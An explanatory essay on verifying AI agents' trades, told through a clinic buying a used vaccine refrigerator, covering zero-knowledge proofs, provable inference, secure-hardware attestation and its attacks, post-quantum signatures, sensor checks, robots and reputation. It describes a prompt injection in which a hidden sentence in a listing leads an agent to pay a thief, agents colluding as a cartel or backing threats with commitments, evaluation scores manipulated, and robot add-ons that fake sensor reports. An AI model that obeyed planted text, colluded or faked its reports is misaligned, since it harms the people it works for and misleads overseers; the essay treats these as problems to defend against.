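Forgetting can leave the person whose data is deleted worse off. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days without knowing his limit, the most he would pay each day. The limit is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £100. A pharmacist who remembers him charges £30 on the first day. If he buys, she charges £60 on the second, and otherwise £30 again. Knowing this, he buys on the first day only if his limit is at least £60, and she earns £45 on average. If she provably forgets him, she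 can charge £50 on both days and earn £50 on average. But the customer's average gain, by the same arithmetic, falls from £32.50 to £25.

### Gaps, mistakes and threats

No contract covers everything. Suppose a smart contract releases the clinic's money after a week of refrigerator readings between 2°C and 8°C, and the clinic has a power cut on the fourth day. The program refunds the clinic even though the refrigerator is sound. A judge would ask what the two sides had meant. It is probably best to automate only the clear cases and leave the others to an arbiter. Agents could also write terms in ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes tests in which language models negotiated their own contracts, in forms ranging from prose to code. They performed poorly in asymmetric settings, which is discouraging for a clinic facing a professional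 dealer.

Programs also carry out mistakes exactly as written. If the clinic's agent enters seven hours instead of seven days, the money may be released before anyone has plugged in the machine. Mathematical proofs can rule out some errors. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) presents a proof that an escrow program's logic is correct if both sides follow the protocol to the end, but a buyer who has received the goods could fail to confirm it. Schwartzbach's design solves that problem by counting a silent buyer as satisfied, but a clinic that closes for a holiday could lose its money.

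No proof can show that the clinic wanted the terms its agent wrote. A right to cancel would help, but a dishonest clinic could use it as easily as a mistaken one. Letting either side cancel until the reseller ships seems a reasonable compromise, since neither will have lost much by then.

Agents can also use commitments to back threats. The reseller's agent could bind itself to refuse anything below £1,950. The clinic would then do best to pay, keeping £50 of the £800. If the clinic's agent had already bound itself to refuse anything above £1,250, there would be no sale. Simulation has the same problem. Kovarik and colleagues note that an agent could demand the right to cheat whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. They reply that both sides must agree to use the machine, and each will do so only if it expects to benefit. That is less reassuring if a dominant marketplace requires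 traders to use it.

Forgetting can be a defence against threats. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that kills people who resist extortion, so that later victims will pay. If all the local businesses visibly forget the gang's record, the gang gains nothing by building one. Forgetting can also be used to pressure others. In another example, a carpet buyer visibly makes himself unable to remember how long he has been haggling. The seller, who asked for $10,000, realises that waiting won't change the buyer's mind and accepts $4,000.

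The kind of cooperation that lets the clinic and the reseller complete a sale can also let two resellers form a cartel. Each reseller could publish an agent that charges £2,000 as long as the other's code does the same. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments that used cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, and found that greater transparency let more of that cooperation survive.

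Their result on hidden changes suggests a remedy. A marketplace could let buyers inspect sellers' agents, stop sellers from inspecting one another's, and keep individual quotes private. A reseller could then secretly offer the clinic £1,500, and the other members of the cartel couldn't punish it because they wouldn't see the discount. The marketplace would still have to stop resellers from posing as buyers to inspect their rivals' agents.

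## What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Several of the promises described so far depend on what software the other side is running. The reseller can move his agent to a cheaper model overnight, and a manufacturer that promises to forget a secret can keep a copy. ARIA looks to two kinds of tools for evidence that such promises are kept. Programmable cryptography uses mathematics to prove facts about a computation, or to compute on data that stays encrypted. Secure hardware is a chip that shields a running program from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the program. In February 2026, ARIA considered secure hardware already practical but weaker than programmable cryptography, which was too slow for many uses.

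### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the clinic wants to prove that it holds the private key *x* that matches its public key *h*. Here *h* = *g*ˣ, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that nobody knows a practical way to work back from *h* to *x*. The clinic picks a random number *r* and sends *a* = *g*ʳ. The reseller's agent then flips a coin and asks for *r* on heads or *r* + *x* on tails. It checks the answer by raising *g* to the power of that answer, which should give *a* on heads and *a* × *h* on tails.

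Anyone who could answer both questions could subtract one answer from the other and get *x*. An impostor who doesn't know *x* can therefore prepare for only one of them, and each coin flip has a 50% chance of picking the other. His chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The reseller's agent learns nothing about *x*, because the clinic picks a new *r* each time and either answer by itself is a random number.

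Practical systems replace the coin with a hash, so the whole proof is a single file that anyone can check later. They also handle much longer statements by turning each step of a program into an equation and proving that all the equations hold.

Before he sets the refrigerator aside, the reseller may want to know that the buyer is a licensed clinic with £1,600 to spend. The clinic can prove this without showing its accounts:

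1. The health regulator signs a credential that ties the clinic's licence to its public key. The bank signs a dated statement of the balance, tied to the same key.
2. The reseller's agent sends the amount, the date and a random number, so that the clinic can't reuse an old proof. It already has the regulator's and the bank's public keys.
3. The clinic's software runs a checking program on its private documents. The program tests both signatures, confirms that the licence is in date and the balance is at least £1,600, and checks that the clinic holds the matching private key. The software then produces a proof that every test passed.
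4. The reseller's agent checks the proof, without ever receiving the documents.

The reseller learns that the clinic has at least £1,600, but not whether it has £1,700 or £170,000. A bank statement would have shown him the exact balance, and he might have raised his price. The proof doesn't reserve the money, though. The clinic could spend it an hour later, or use the same balance to convince ten sellers, so the reseller still needs escrow.

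### Proving which model answered

The same mathematics can cover a language model, because a model computes its reply through a very long calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) states that such a proof shows that the reply *y* equals *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the published procedure for running the model, *W* is a set of model weights that the provider committed to in advance, *x* is the prompt, and *r* is a random seed that the provider did not choose. A reseller who could choose the seed might try different seeds until his agent gave a flattering answer.

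The clinic might want this proof from its own supplier. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The customer can't reliably detect this by reading the replies.

Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate of about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model with 13 billion parameters. A year later, Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, the system behind that estimate. For a £1,600 refrigerator, 6.4 cents is negligible, but it is nine times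 the median agent payment of $0.007 in Srivastava and Paul's data.

The provider must also run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. In Solberg's main test, this version produced the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

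Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights and has proved output from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. But according to Solberg, each proof covers a single token by default, and a reply that has been cut short still passes as a complete one. For example, someone could cut "The compressor is sound unless the room is warm" to "The compressor is sound". Sable's proof, by contrast, covers the point at which the model stopped.

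A spot check takes much less computation than a full proof, but it can miss a small change. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only a sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Attestation, step by step

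Secure hardware avoids most of this work. The chip runs the program normally, in memory that it encrypts and that the machine's owner can't read through ordinary software. Attestation is the process by which the chip tells an outsider which program it has loaded. If the reseller's agent runs on such a chip, the clinic can check it like this:

1. The chip measures the program. It computes a hash of the software as it loads. To catch a change of model or instructions, the measurement has to include those too.
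2. The clinic's agent sends a random number, so that the reseller can't replay an old report.
3. The chip signs a report. The report contains the measurement, the random number and a public key that the program has just created, and the chip signs it with an attestation key that should never leave the hardware.
4. The clinic's agent checks the signature. It follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the maker's root key, which it already has, and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked any of them and that the chip's own software is up to date.
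5. The clinic's agent compares the measurement with the hash of a program that someone it trusts has reviewed.
6. The two sides communicate using the program's new key, so the clinic knows that later messages come from the program in the report.

Large models also need a protected graphics processor, which produces its own report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests both processors together. The paper found that this didn't slow the model down.

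Protected mode can run with little loss of throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the low figure, but the H100 result, from ETH Zurich, makes that figure plausible.

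### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on protected servers from Intel and AMD. They extracted secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still passed Intel's checks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these keys let them run AI programs with no protection. Nvidia's protected processors were also affected because they rely on attestation by the server's main processor, according to SecurityWeek. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

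These attacks require physical access to the server. Unmitigated Risk estimates that the TEE.fail equipment costs about $1,000. It also lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD chips check updates to their internal code. An attacker needed administrator control of the machine to exploit that flaw, but not physical access. AMD issued a fix.

Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by saying it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. Their position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers. It helps the clinic much less, because a reseller who keeps a server in his back office has the access the attack needs. If he rents one from a large cloud company, the clinic has to trust the company's staff instead, and should ask the company to confirm that the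 chip in the report is one of its own.

| Method | Extra computing for a language model | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | 41 to 50 times | The mathematics and the checking software |
| FlashProve | 70 to 95 times | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Secure hardware | 1 to 8 per cent if well configured | The chip's maker and everyone with physical access |

The FlashProve figure comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds and requires a 135-megabyte download, while an attestation report is small and quick to check.

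ARIA suggests using secure hardware for low-stakes dealings and cryptography for high-stakes ones that are simple or can tolerate the overhead. That works as a starting point, but the stakes can exceed the value of a single sale. A fraudster who extracts one attestation key can use it in thousands of small sales until the maker revokes it.

### What a correct run leaves open

All of these tools support only the claim that program *P*, given input *x*, produced output *y*. Attestation supports it indirectly, by showing that *P* was loaded and holds the key that signed *y*. None of the tools shows that *x* was true, that *P* is well designed, or that *y* serves the user.

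Suppose the clinic's agent runs on protected hardware with exactly the model and instructions the manager approved. A listing contains a hidden sentence saying the seller's bank details have changed, and the agent sends £1,600 to a thief. Here *P* is the approved agent, *x* includes the planted sentence and *y* is the payment order. The attestation and a proof of every step of the model's calculation are both valid, as they would be if the agent had ignored the sentence. They rule out a substituted model or tampering by the operator, which helps anyone who later investigates, but they don't prevent the theft.

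The reseller could exploit the limit by writing a program that describes every refrigerator as "fully tested" and obtaining a genuine attestation for it. Someone who read a short program would notice, but reading a model's weights reveals very little about how it will behave. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, point out that a simple rule-based bot can be formally verified against its specification, but current methods can't do this for a 13-billion-parameter language model.

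If the reseller proves that his agent scored 95 per cent on an honesty test, he has shown only that the score was calculated correctly, not that the agent is honest. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's owner can still manipulate the result through the training data, the test data or the choice of metric.

Attesting a smaller component, such as a guard program that enforces the mandate's limits, is often more useful than attesting the agent itself. If the guard is a few dozen lines long, an engineer can read all of it, and an attestation then shows that the program she read is the one that holds the payment key.

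### Models that prove their answers

Sometimes a model can prove that its answer is right, which is a stronger claim than having computed it as promised. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then respond to questions from a verifier, a program that people write by hand for one type of problem. The verifier must have two properties:

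- Completeness: an honest prover with the correct answer always convinces it.
- Soundness: if the answer is wrong, no prover can convince it with probability greater than *s*, however powerful that prover is.

A model that scores 90 per cent on an algebra test may still get a particular question wrong. Soundness holds for every question, so the user can rely on an answer the verifier accepts without trusting the model. If the verifier accepts the model's answers to a share *β* of questions, at least a share *β* − *s* of its answers are correct, where *s* is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

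Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer. For 2,000 and 1,200 the answer is 400. One way to prove it is to note that 400 divides both numbers and that

400 = 2 × 1,200 − 2,000.

Any number that divides both 1,200 and 2,000 also divides the right-hand side, and therefore 400, so no common divisor can be larger than 400. Checking this takes a few lines of arithmetic, however the model found it.

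This approach needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Given one, it can in theory cover a wide range of problems, because interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Some of these problems take impractically long to solve, and the honest prover may need that long too. Mathematics suits the approach especially well. Anthropic notes that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, whereas a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

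The clinic's agent could prove that it chose the cheapest of 40 signed offers, or that a delivery route is shorter than 100 miles. It couldn't prove that £1,600 was a fair price or that the manager will be happy with the refrigerator, because nobody can write a verifier for either. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained models. These could handle less precisely defined questions, but they can make mistakes.

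*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines what happens when a fallible human does the checking, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier checks perfectly. If checks were independent, a manager who misses a false claim one time in five would miss it three times in a row less than once in a hundred, but someone who has misunderstood a service record will probably misunderstand it again.

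### If the signatures fail

The regulator's credential, the clinic's mandate and the chip's attestation report are all signed. Someone who could work out private keys from public ones could forge any of them, and a zero-knowledge proof based on a forged licence would still pass. A large quantum computer could work out the private keys for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which are in common use today. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore standardised replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA is for signatures, and ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key.

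On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack matters mainly because it changes how security grows with the size of the problem. Under earlier attacks, doubling the size roughly squared the attacker's work, but under the new one it adds far less. But at the sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from feasible. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers.

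CIRG expects the attack to improve but advises continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems far more easily. Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the findings don't break lattice cryptography.

American security agencies issued a warning on 2 December that may matter more for agents. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

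The agencies didn't name the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He thinks RSA and a larger curve might serve as a stopgap, and that replacing signatures has become urgent. This is one engineer's reading, but if it is right, it affects Intel's attestation reports, which are signed with P-256 keys, and standard Ethereum accounts, which use another 256-bit curve. Sable and FlashProve are less exposed because their proofs rely on hash functions.

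AI is also finding flaws in newer designs. In July, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in HAWK-256, a scheme NIST was considering. Fortunately, no deployed system used the scheme, but the attack shows how quickly a promising design can fail.

Operators of agent infrastructure need to be able to replace its cryptographic algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. Software that labels each signature with its algorithm can switch algorithms in an update. Switching is much harder for a root key built into a chip or a smart contract that nobody can change.

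CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. The clinic's manager could sign each mandate with both RSA and ML-DSA, and a forger would have to break both. This works only if the reseller's software requires both signatures, because software that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker scheme. An ML-DSA signature is also large, at least 2,420 bytes compared with 64 for Ed25519. The extra size is trivial for a refrigerator purchase but noticeable for an agent that signs thousands of small requests.

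## Checking facts about the physical world

A signed temperature reading shows only that a thermometer reported 4°C. The refrigerator may have been at a different temperature, because the thermometer may have drifted and either side may have a reason to falsify the reading. Before the sale, the reseller could put the thermometer in a lunch box with an ice pack. After delivery, a dishonest clinic could warm it with a hair dryer to get a refund from the escrow program.

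Better record-keeping can protect the integrity of sensor readings, but it can't guarantee their accuracy. *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams* (2026) describes protecting weather data with a Merkle tree. Software hashes every reading, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains. If a thermometer takes a reading every minute for a week and signs only the final hash, its owner can prove that any one of the 10,080 readings belongs to the record by sending at most 14 other hashes.

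The clinic needs to separate four questions:

- Is the device genuine?
- Is its reading true?
- Is this the machine in the listing?
- Did the event happen where and when someone says it did?

A genuine thermometer can give a true reading of the wrong refrigerator, so each question needs its own check.

### Is the device genuine?

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, identifies a device by random variations in its manufacture. In one kind, a signal travels down two nearly identical paths through a chip, and the chip outputs a 0 or 1, called the response, depending on which path is faster. The input, called a challenge, sets switches along the paths, so each challenge compares a different pair. Microscopic differences between the paths determine which is faster, and a forger would have to reproduce these differences, which even the factory can't control. According to *Physically Unclonable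 Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), exact physical copying is still infeasible.

Before the thermometer leaves the factory, its maker records the chip's responses to many challenges. The clinic's agent gets unused challenges from the maker, sends them to the thermometer and compares the responses with the record. It never uses a challenge twice, because an eavesdropper could have saved the response.

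The agent can accept an imperfect match. Suppose it collects 128 bits, and heat and age flip 5 per cent of them. The real chip will get about six bits wrong, compared with about 64 for a different chip. If the agent tolerates up to 25 errors, it will almost never reject the real chip, and it will accept a different one less than once in a billion tries.

Imitating a chip's behaviour can be much easier than copying the chip. A chip with 64 switches has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, but *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that a large number of challenges doesn't make the responses unpredictable. Rührmair and colleagues showed that machine-learning models could approximate several designs when trained on enough of their responses, and neural networks later extended the attack to more elaborate designs.

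A weak PUF, which has few responses and keeps them inside the chip, is probably a safer choice for a thermometer. Most memory cells, for example, settle to the same 0 or 1 whenever the power comes on. The chip can rebuild its signing key from that pattern each time, so a thief who opens it while it is switched off finds no stored key.

Either kind of PUF identifies only the chip, so the reseller could still cut the wire to the temperature probe and attach a component that imitates the probe's signal at 4°C.

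### Is the reading true?

Using several thermometers guards against one bad one. If two of them read 4.1°C and 4.3°C, the median (middle value) of three readings will stay between those two figures, however wrong the third is. If each thermometer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, at least two out of three will be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. But the errors aren't independent if the reseller can put all three thermometers in the lunch box.

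It is therefore better to compare different kinds of evidence, preferably from equipment that different people control. A refrigerator can't stay at 4°C in a warm room for a week without using electricity, so the clinic's agent could compare the temperature log with the electricity supplier's meter readings.

The agent could also ask the reseller, at a random time, to put ten litres of room-temperature water in the refrigerator, and then watch how quickly the temperature recovers. Someone faking the readings would have to produce a convincing curve on the spot. The test also gives some evidence about the compressor, which a week of steady readings in a cool room might not.

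### Is this the machine in the listing?

The reseller could pass that test with a good refrigerator and then ship a worn-out one. A serial number on a sticker is easy to copy, and *Multispectral Quantum Dot Tags for Advanced Anticounterfeiting Applications* notes that barcodes, holograms and secure QR codes can now be copied too.

Optical PUFs use random patterns that a camera can read. Sargeni, Dimaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Inkjet‐Printed Physical Unclonable Functions For Secure Authentication*, made tags from the random way ink droplets land on materials such as paper. The tags survived mechanical stress and chemicals, and consumer-grade devices can read them. A manufacturer could store an image of each refrigerator's tag, and a nurse could photograph the tag on delivery and compare the two images. Most optical tags can't change, according to *Solvent-triggered reconfiguration of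 optical physical unclonable functions*, so the manufacturer has little defence once someone has compromised a tag.

The nurse has to be standing in front of the refrigerator, because a reseller who sends the photograph could use an old one or one of another refrigerator. He could also move the tag from a good refrigerator to a bad one, unless removing the tag destroys it.

A tag identifies the machine but doesn't record its history, so the clinic also needs a supply-chain record, in which each firm that makes, stores, repairs or sells the refrigerator signs an entry under the same serial number. Firms may be reluctant to share these records because they contain trade secrets. *OreProof* (2026), a paper on tracing minerals, describes how a firm can commit to hidden data and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a value lies within an approved range. The reseller could similarly prove that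 an engineer serviced the refrigerator within the past year without naming the hospital that owned it.

A signed record is most vulnerable at its first entry. If someone mixes ore from a banned mine into an approved batch before the first weighing, the record will be wrong even if every later signature is genuine. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a sound institution with weak ones, because valid signatures give false assurance. This seems right when the signatures persuade buyers to skip an inspection they would otherwise have made.

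### Was it there, and when?

Suppose the reseller's courier claims to have delivered the refrigerator at 14:10 on Thursday. The satellite position from his phone is just another sensor reading. Distance bounding gives stronger evidence because no signal travels faster than light.

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) introduced distance bounding to stop relay attacks, which pass messages between a lock and a distant key. Two thieves can open a car this way if one stands beside it with a radio and the other holds a second radio near the key in the owner's house.

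The clinic's loading bay could send a challenge to a chip in the refrigerator and time the reply. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, give the greatest possible distance as

*d* = *c* × (*t* − *t*₀) / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the total time and *t*₀ is the time the chip takes to answer. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, which is a billionth of a second. The signal has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of travel allows at most 15 cm of distance. If the reply arrives after 45 nanoseconds and the chip takes 5 of them to answer, the chip is at most 6 metres away.

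The time allowed for answering has to be very short, because if the loading bay gave the chip a millisecond to compute a signature, a faster chip could pass the check from almost 150 km away. The devices therefore do the slow cryptography beforehand. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, both devices use a shared key to compute the same two secret strings of bits. In each timed round, the loading bay sends a random bit that selects one of the strings, and the chip immediately replies with the next bit of that string.

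A relay that is too slow to fetch each answer can question the chip in advance, guessing which string the loading bay will select. It guesses correctly half the time, and when it guesses wrong it still has an even chance of sending the right bit, so it passes each round with probability ¾. Its chance of passing 64 rounds is about one in 100 million.

A pass shows that a chip with the right key was within 6 metres of the loading bay at a time recorded by the clinic's own clock. The refrigerator could still be in a warehouse if the courier brought only the chip.

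### All four checks on one refrigerator

These checks support one another only if they apply to the same object. A manufacturer could seal a chip with a PUF inside the compressor housing, attach a temperature probe that breaks if someone pulls it out, and list the chip in the service record. The same chip would sign the temperature log and respond to the identity check at the loading bay. To cheat, the reseller would have to open the housing and rewire the probe without leaving damage. That is a lot of work for one £1,600 sale, but it might be profitable for a dealer with a hundred bad machines.

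Some doubts would remain. The refrigerator may have spent a summer in a hot van before anyone started keeping records, or the probe may sit in the coldest corner while vaccines on the top shelf get too warm. A compressor that works today can also fail next month.

The clinic doesn't have to remove every doubt. At £1,600 it can accept a chance of about 3.3 per cent that the refrigerator ruins its stock. Suppose it starts by putting that chance at 10 per cent, and its checks never reject a sound machine but miss a share *m* of the faulty ones. After a pass, the chance of a fault is

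0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9).

This falls below the limit when *m* is less than about 0.31. Checks that catch 70 per cent of faulty machines would let the clinic roughly break even, and better checks would leave some money to cover their cost. Few used refrigerators contain special chips, but the clinic could post one of its own thermometers to the reseller or pay a local engineer to look at the machine.

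### Agents with bodies

A delivery robot is harder to check because it both does the job and reports on it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) considers an attacker who hides malicious code in a third-party add-on for ROS 2, open-source software used in many robots. The code changes the robot's movements and replaces its camera images and joint positions with fake ones that match the assigned task. The attacker doesn't need administrator control or the robot's security credentials. An operator who sees only this data may believe the robot did the job correctly. The paper assumes the operator has no independent sensor watching the robot, so a separate camera at the loading bay would be a sensible defence.

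Commercial products have had serious flaws too. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep through its internet connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots that let someone within Bluetooth range take control. A compromised robot could then spread the attack to other robots nearby.

A robot's identity also involves more than its model. *Governable Individuals* (2026) argues that operators need to govern the individual robot, with its own body, history and authority. If they identify it by a hash of its model's weights, the hash will no longer match after the first update. A fleet owner may also move the software to a different body, and software that carries refrigerators safely with one pair of arms may drop them with another.

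*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the model should only suggest actions, while a separate layer carries out those that are authorised and physically constrains the machine. For example, a speed limit in the motor controller would do the same job as the card issuer's spending limit.

Such limits are especially valuable because physical acts are harder to reverse than payments. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time. If the bank recovers nine in ten mistaken payments, each £1,600 payment carries an expected loss of £1.60. If the mistake is unplugging a refrigerator that holds £10,000 of vaccines, nobody can recover the spoiled stock, and the expected loss is £100. It is therefore worth spending much more on a check before unplugging than on a check before paying. The robot could also run the new refrigerator for a day before it unplugs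 the old one.

Robots that work in groups need to know which neighbours to believe. ARIA points to *Secure and secret cooperation in robotic swarms*, in which Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and colleagues encoded a swarm's mission in a Merkle tree. The robots exchanged cryptographic proofs and completed tasks in sequence without knowing the mission's overall aim, so someone who captured a robot would learn little from it.

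*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) presents a method in which robots use the physical properties of radio signals to judge whether their neighbours are legitimate. For instance, one machine posing as five robots sends all five signals from the same place. These clues are uncertain, so the method accounts for how confident each robot is in them.

### Physical and biological sources of trust

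ARIA is funding research on physical and biological sources of trust, which it calls "nature crypto". It plans to give £2 million to £3 million to a research centre and £100,000 to £300,000 to each of several smaller projects. Possible topics include authenticated readings, tamper-resistant sensors, physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and DNA watermarks, which are identifying sequences written into an organism's DNA.

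Much of this research is at an early stage. ARIA describes protein cryptography as close to non-existent. Researchers have proposed several versions of distance bounding based on quantum physics, but *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) found none with a formal proof of security against the standard kinds of fraud.

ARIA also funded 14 short discovery projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. They include work on verifiable supply-chain data at Cambridge, trusted molecular memory at Edinburgh, the digital identity of robots, and ways to measure physical interaction between robots. Each project could receive up to £20,000, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, so all 14 together received at most £280,000. That is enough to map out some problems but hardly enough to build a secure sensor and have experts attack it.

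### The Arena

ARIA's Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run small organisations. The agents will trade with one another, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027, later than it first planned.

Andon Labs, one of the firms building the Arena, installed an AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's office about a year before June 2026. The firm's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. The Arena should be a harder test because it will pay people to make the agents fail.

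ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) proposes measuring what each task costs and how well an agent performs across different challenges, alongside scores for utility and security. One challenge under consideration would require an "unforgeable physical receipt", meaning proof that a robot performed a claimed action. In another, teams of robots would map a disaster site while some agents share false information. Robots might also have to build an object from parts bought from hostile suppliers.

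The initial prize pool is £8 million, and winners must publish their agents' code to collect their money. Successful attacks will probably be better evidence than a lack of them, because if nobody breaks an agent's security policy, the agent may be secure, or the red teams may have concentrated on easier targets. ARIA tentatively plans to share £250,000 among the active challenges each quarter, and someone who discovers how to rob real agents might earn more by keeping the method secret.

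### Easier to verify, easier to watch

Sensors that check machines also record people. A sensor on the refrigerator door reveals when nurses come and go, and an electricity meter reveals when the clinic is empty. ARIA acknowledges that making the real world more verifiable could invite surveillance programmes that breach people's right to privacy.

ARIA proposes to ban uses that could lead to surveillance and biometric inferences in the Arena. It would require accounting in the style of differential privacy for data about people. Differential privacy adds measured noise to published results and tracks how much they could reveal about any one person. A board drawn from universities, industry and civil society would rule on changes to the challenges.

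These safeguards cover the programme, not what others later do with its tools. ARIA requires the teams it funds to release their software under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let anyone use it, including for surveillance.

Careful design can reduce how much information people have to hand over. The refrigerator's chip could prove that the temperature stayed between 2°C and 8°C all week and then delete the detailed log. ARIA's example of a delivery van that pays residents a fee to enter their street is harder. If the street's system records every number plate, it will build a history of drivers' movements. Vans could instead present prepaid tokens that don't identify them. But a camera would still have to look at every van to catch those without tokens, and drivers would have to rely on the camera's owner to delete the images of vans with tokens.

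## Past conduct as evidence

The clinic could send a thermometer to every reseller it considers, but it would be cheaper to find out how each one's earlier customers fared. A reputation is what others believe about a party because of its past conduct. It informs buyers and gives the reseller a reason to behave well, because a bad sale can lose him future customers.

A reputation can provide evidence of honesty or an incentive to be honest without providing both. A reseller about to retire may have a spotless record and nothing to lose by cheating, while a new reseller who hopes to trade for thirty years has a strong incentive to be honest but no record to show.

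A buyer needs a fairly long record to learn much about rare faults. If more than 3 in every *n* of a reseller's machines were ruinously faulty, he would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing *n* sales without such a fault. At a price of £1,600, the clinic can accept about a 3.3 per cent chance of a ruinous fault, so it would want to see about 90 clean sales of similar machines.

### When a good name is worth keeping

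The reseller earns £400 on each honest sale. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next sale compared with this one. It is lower if he is impatient, sells rarely or may soon go out of business. Honest trade is then worth

400 + 400δ + 400δ² + … = 400 / (1 − δ).

If he ships junk, he makes £1,600 once and nobody buys from him again. He therefore stays honest if

400 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,600,

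which means that δ must be at least 0.75.

This assumes that every future buyer hears about the fraud. If the fraud becomes known only with probability *q*, and he carries on as before when it doesn't, δ must be at least 3 / (3 + *q*), which is about 0.86 when *q* is 0.5.

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also gives the agent the chance to steal more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger. In the simplest case, each deal barely changes the agent's record and the agent posts no deposit. Temptation then grows with reputation if the share of the money that the agent could steal is more than *f* / (1 − δ), where *f* is the share it earns as a fee and δ is its discount factor, which is higher the more it values future income. For an agent that earns 6 per cent and could steal 70 per cent, theft becomes more tempting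 as its reputation grows unless δ is above about 0.91.

### Starting again for £5

If a new identity costs £5 and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, the reseller can ship junk, take the £1,600 and come back under a new name. He clears £1,595 each time instead of £400, so cheating pays better whatever δ is. To deter him, a new identity would have to cost at least £1,200, the extra he makes by cheating once.

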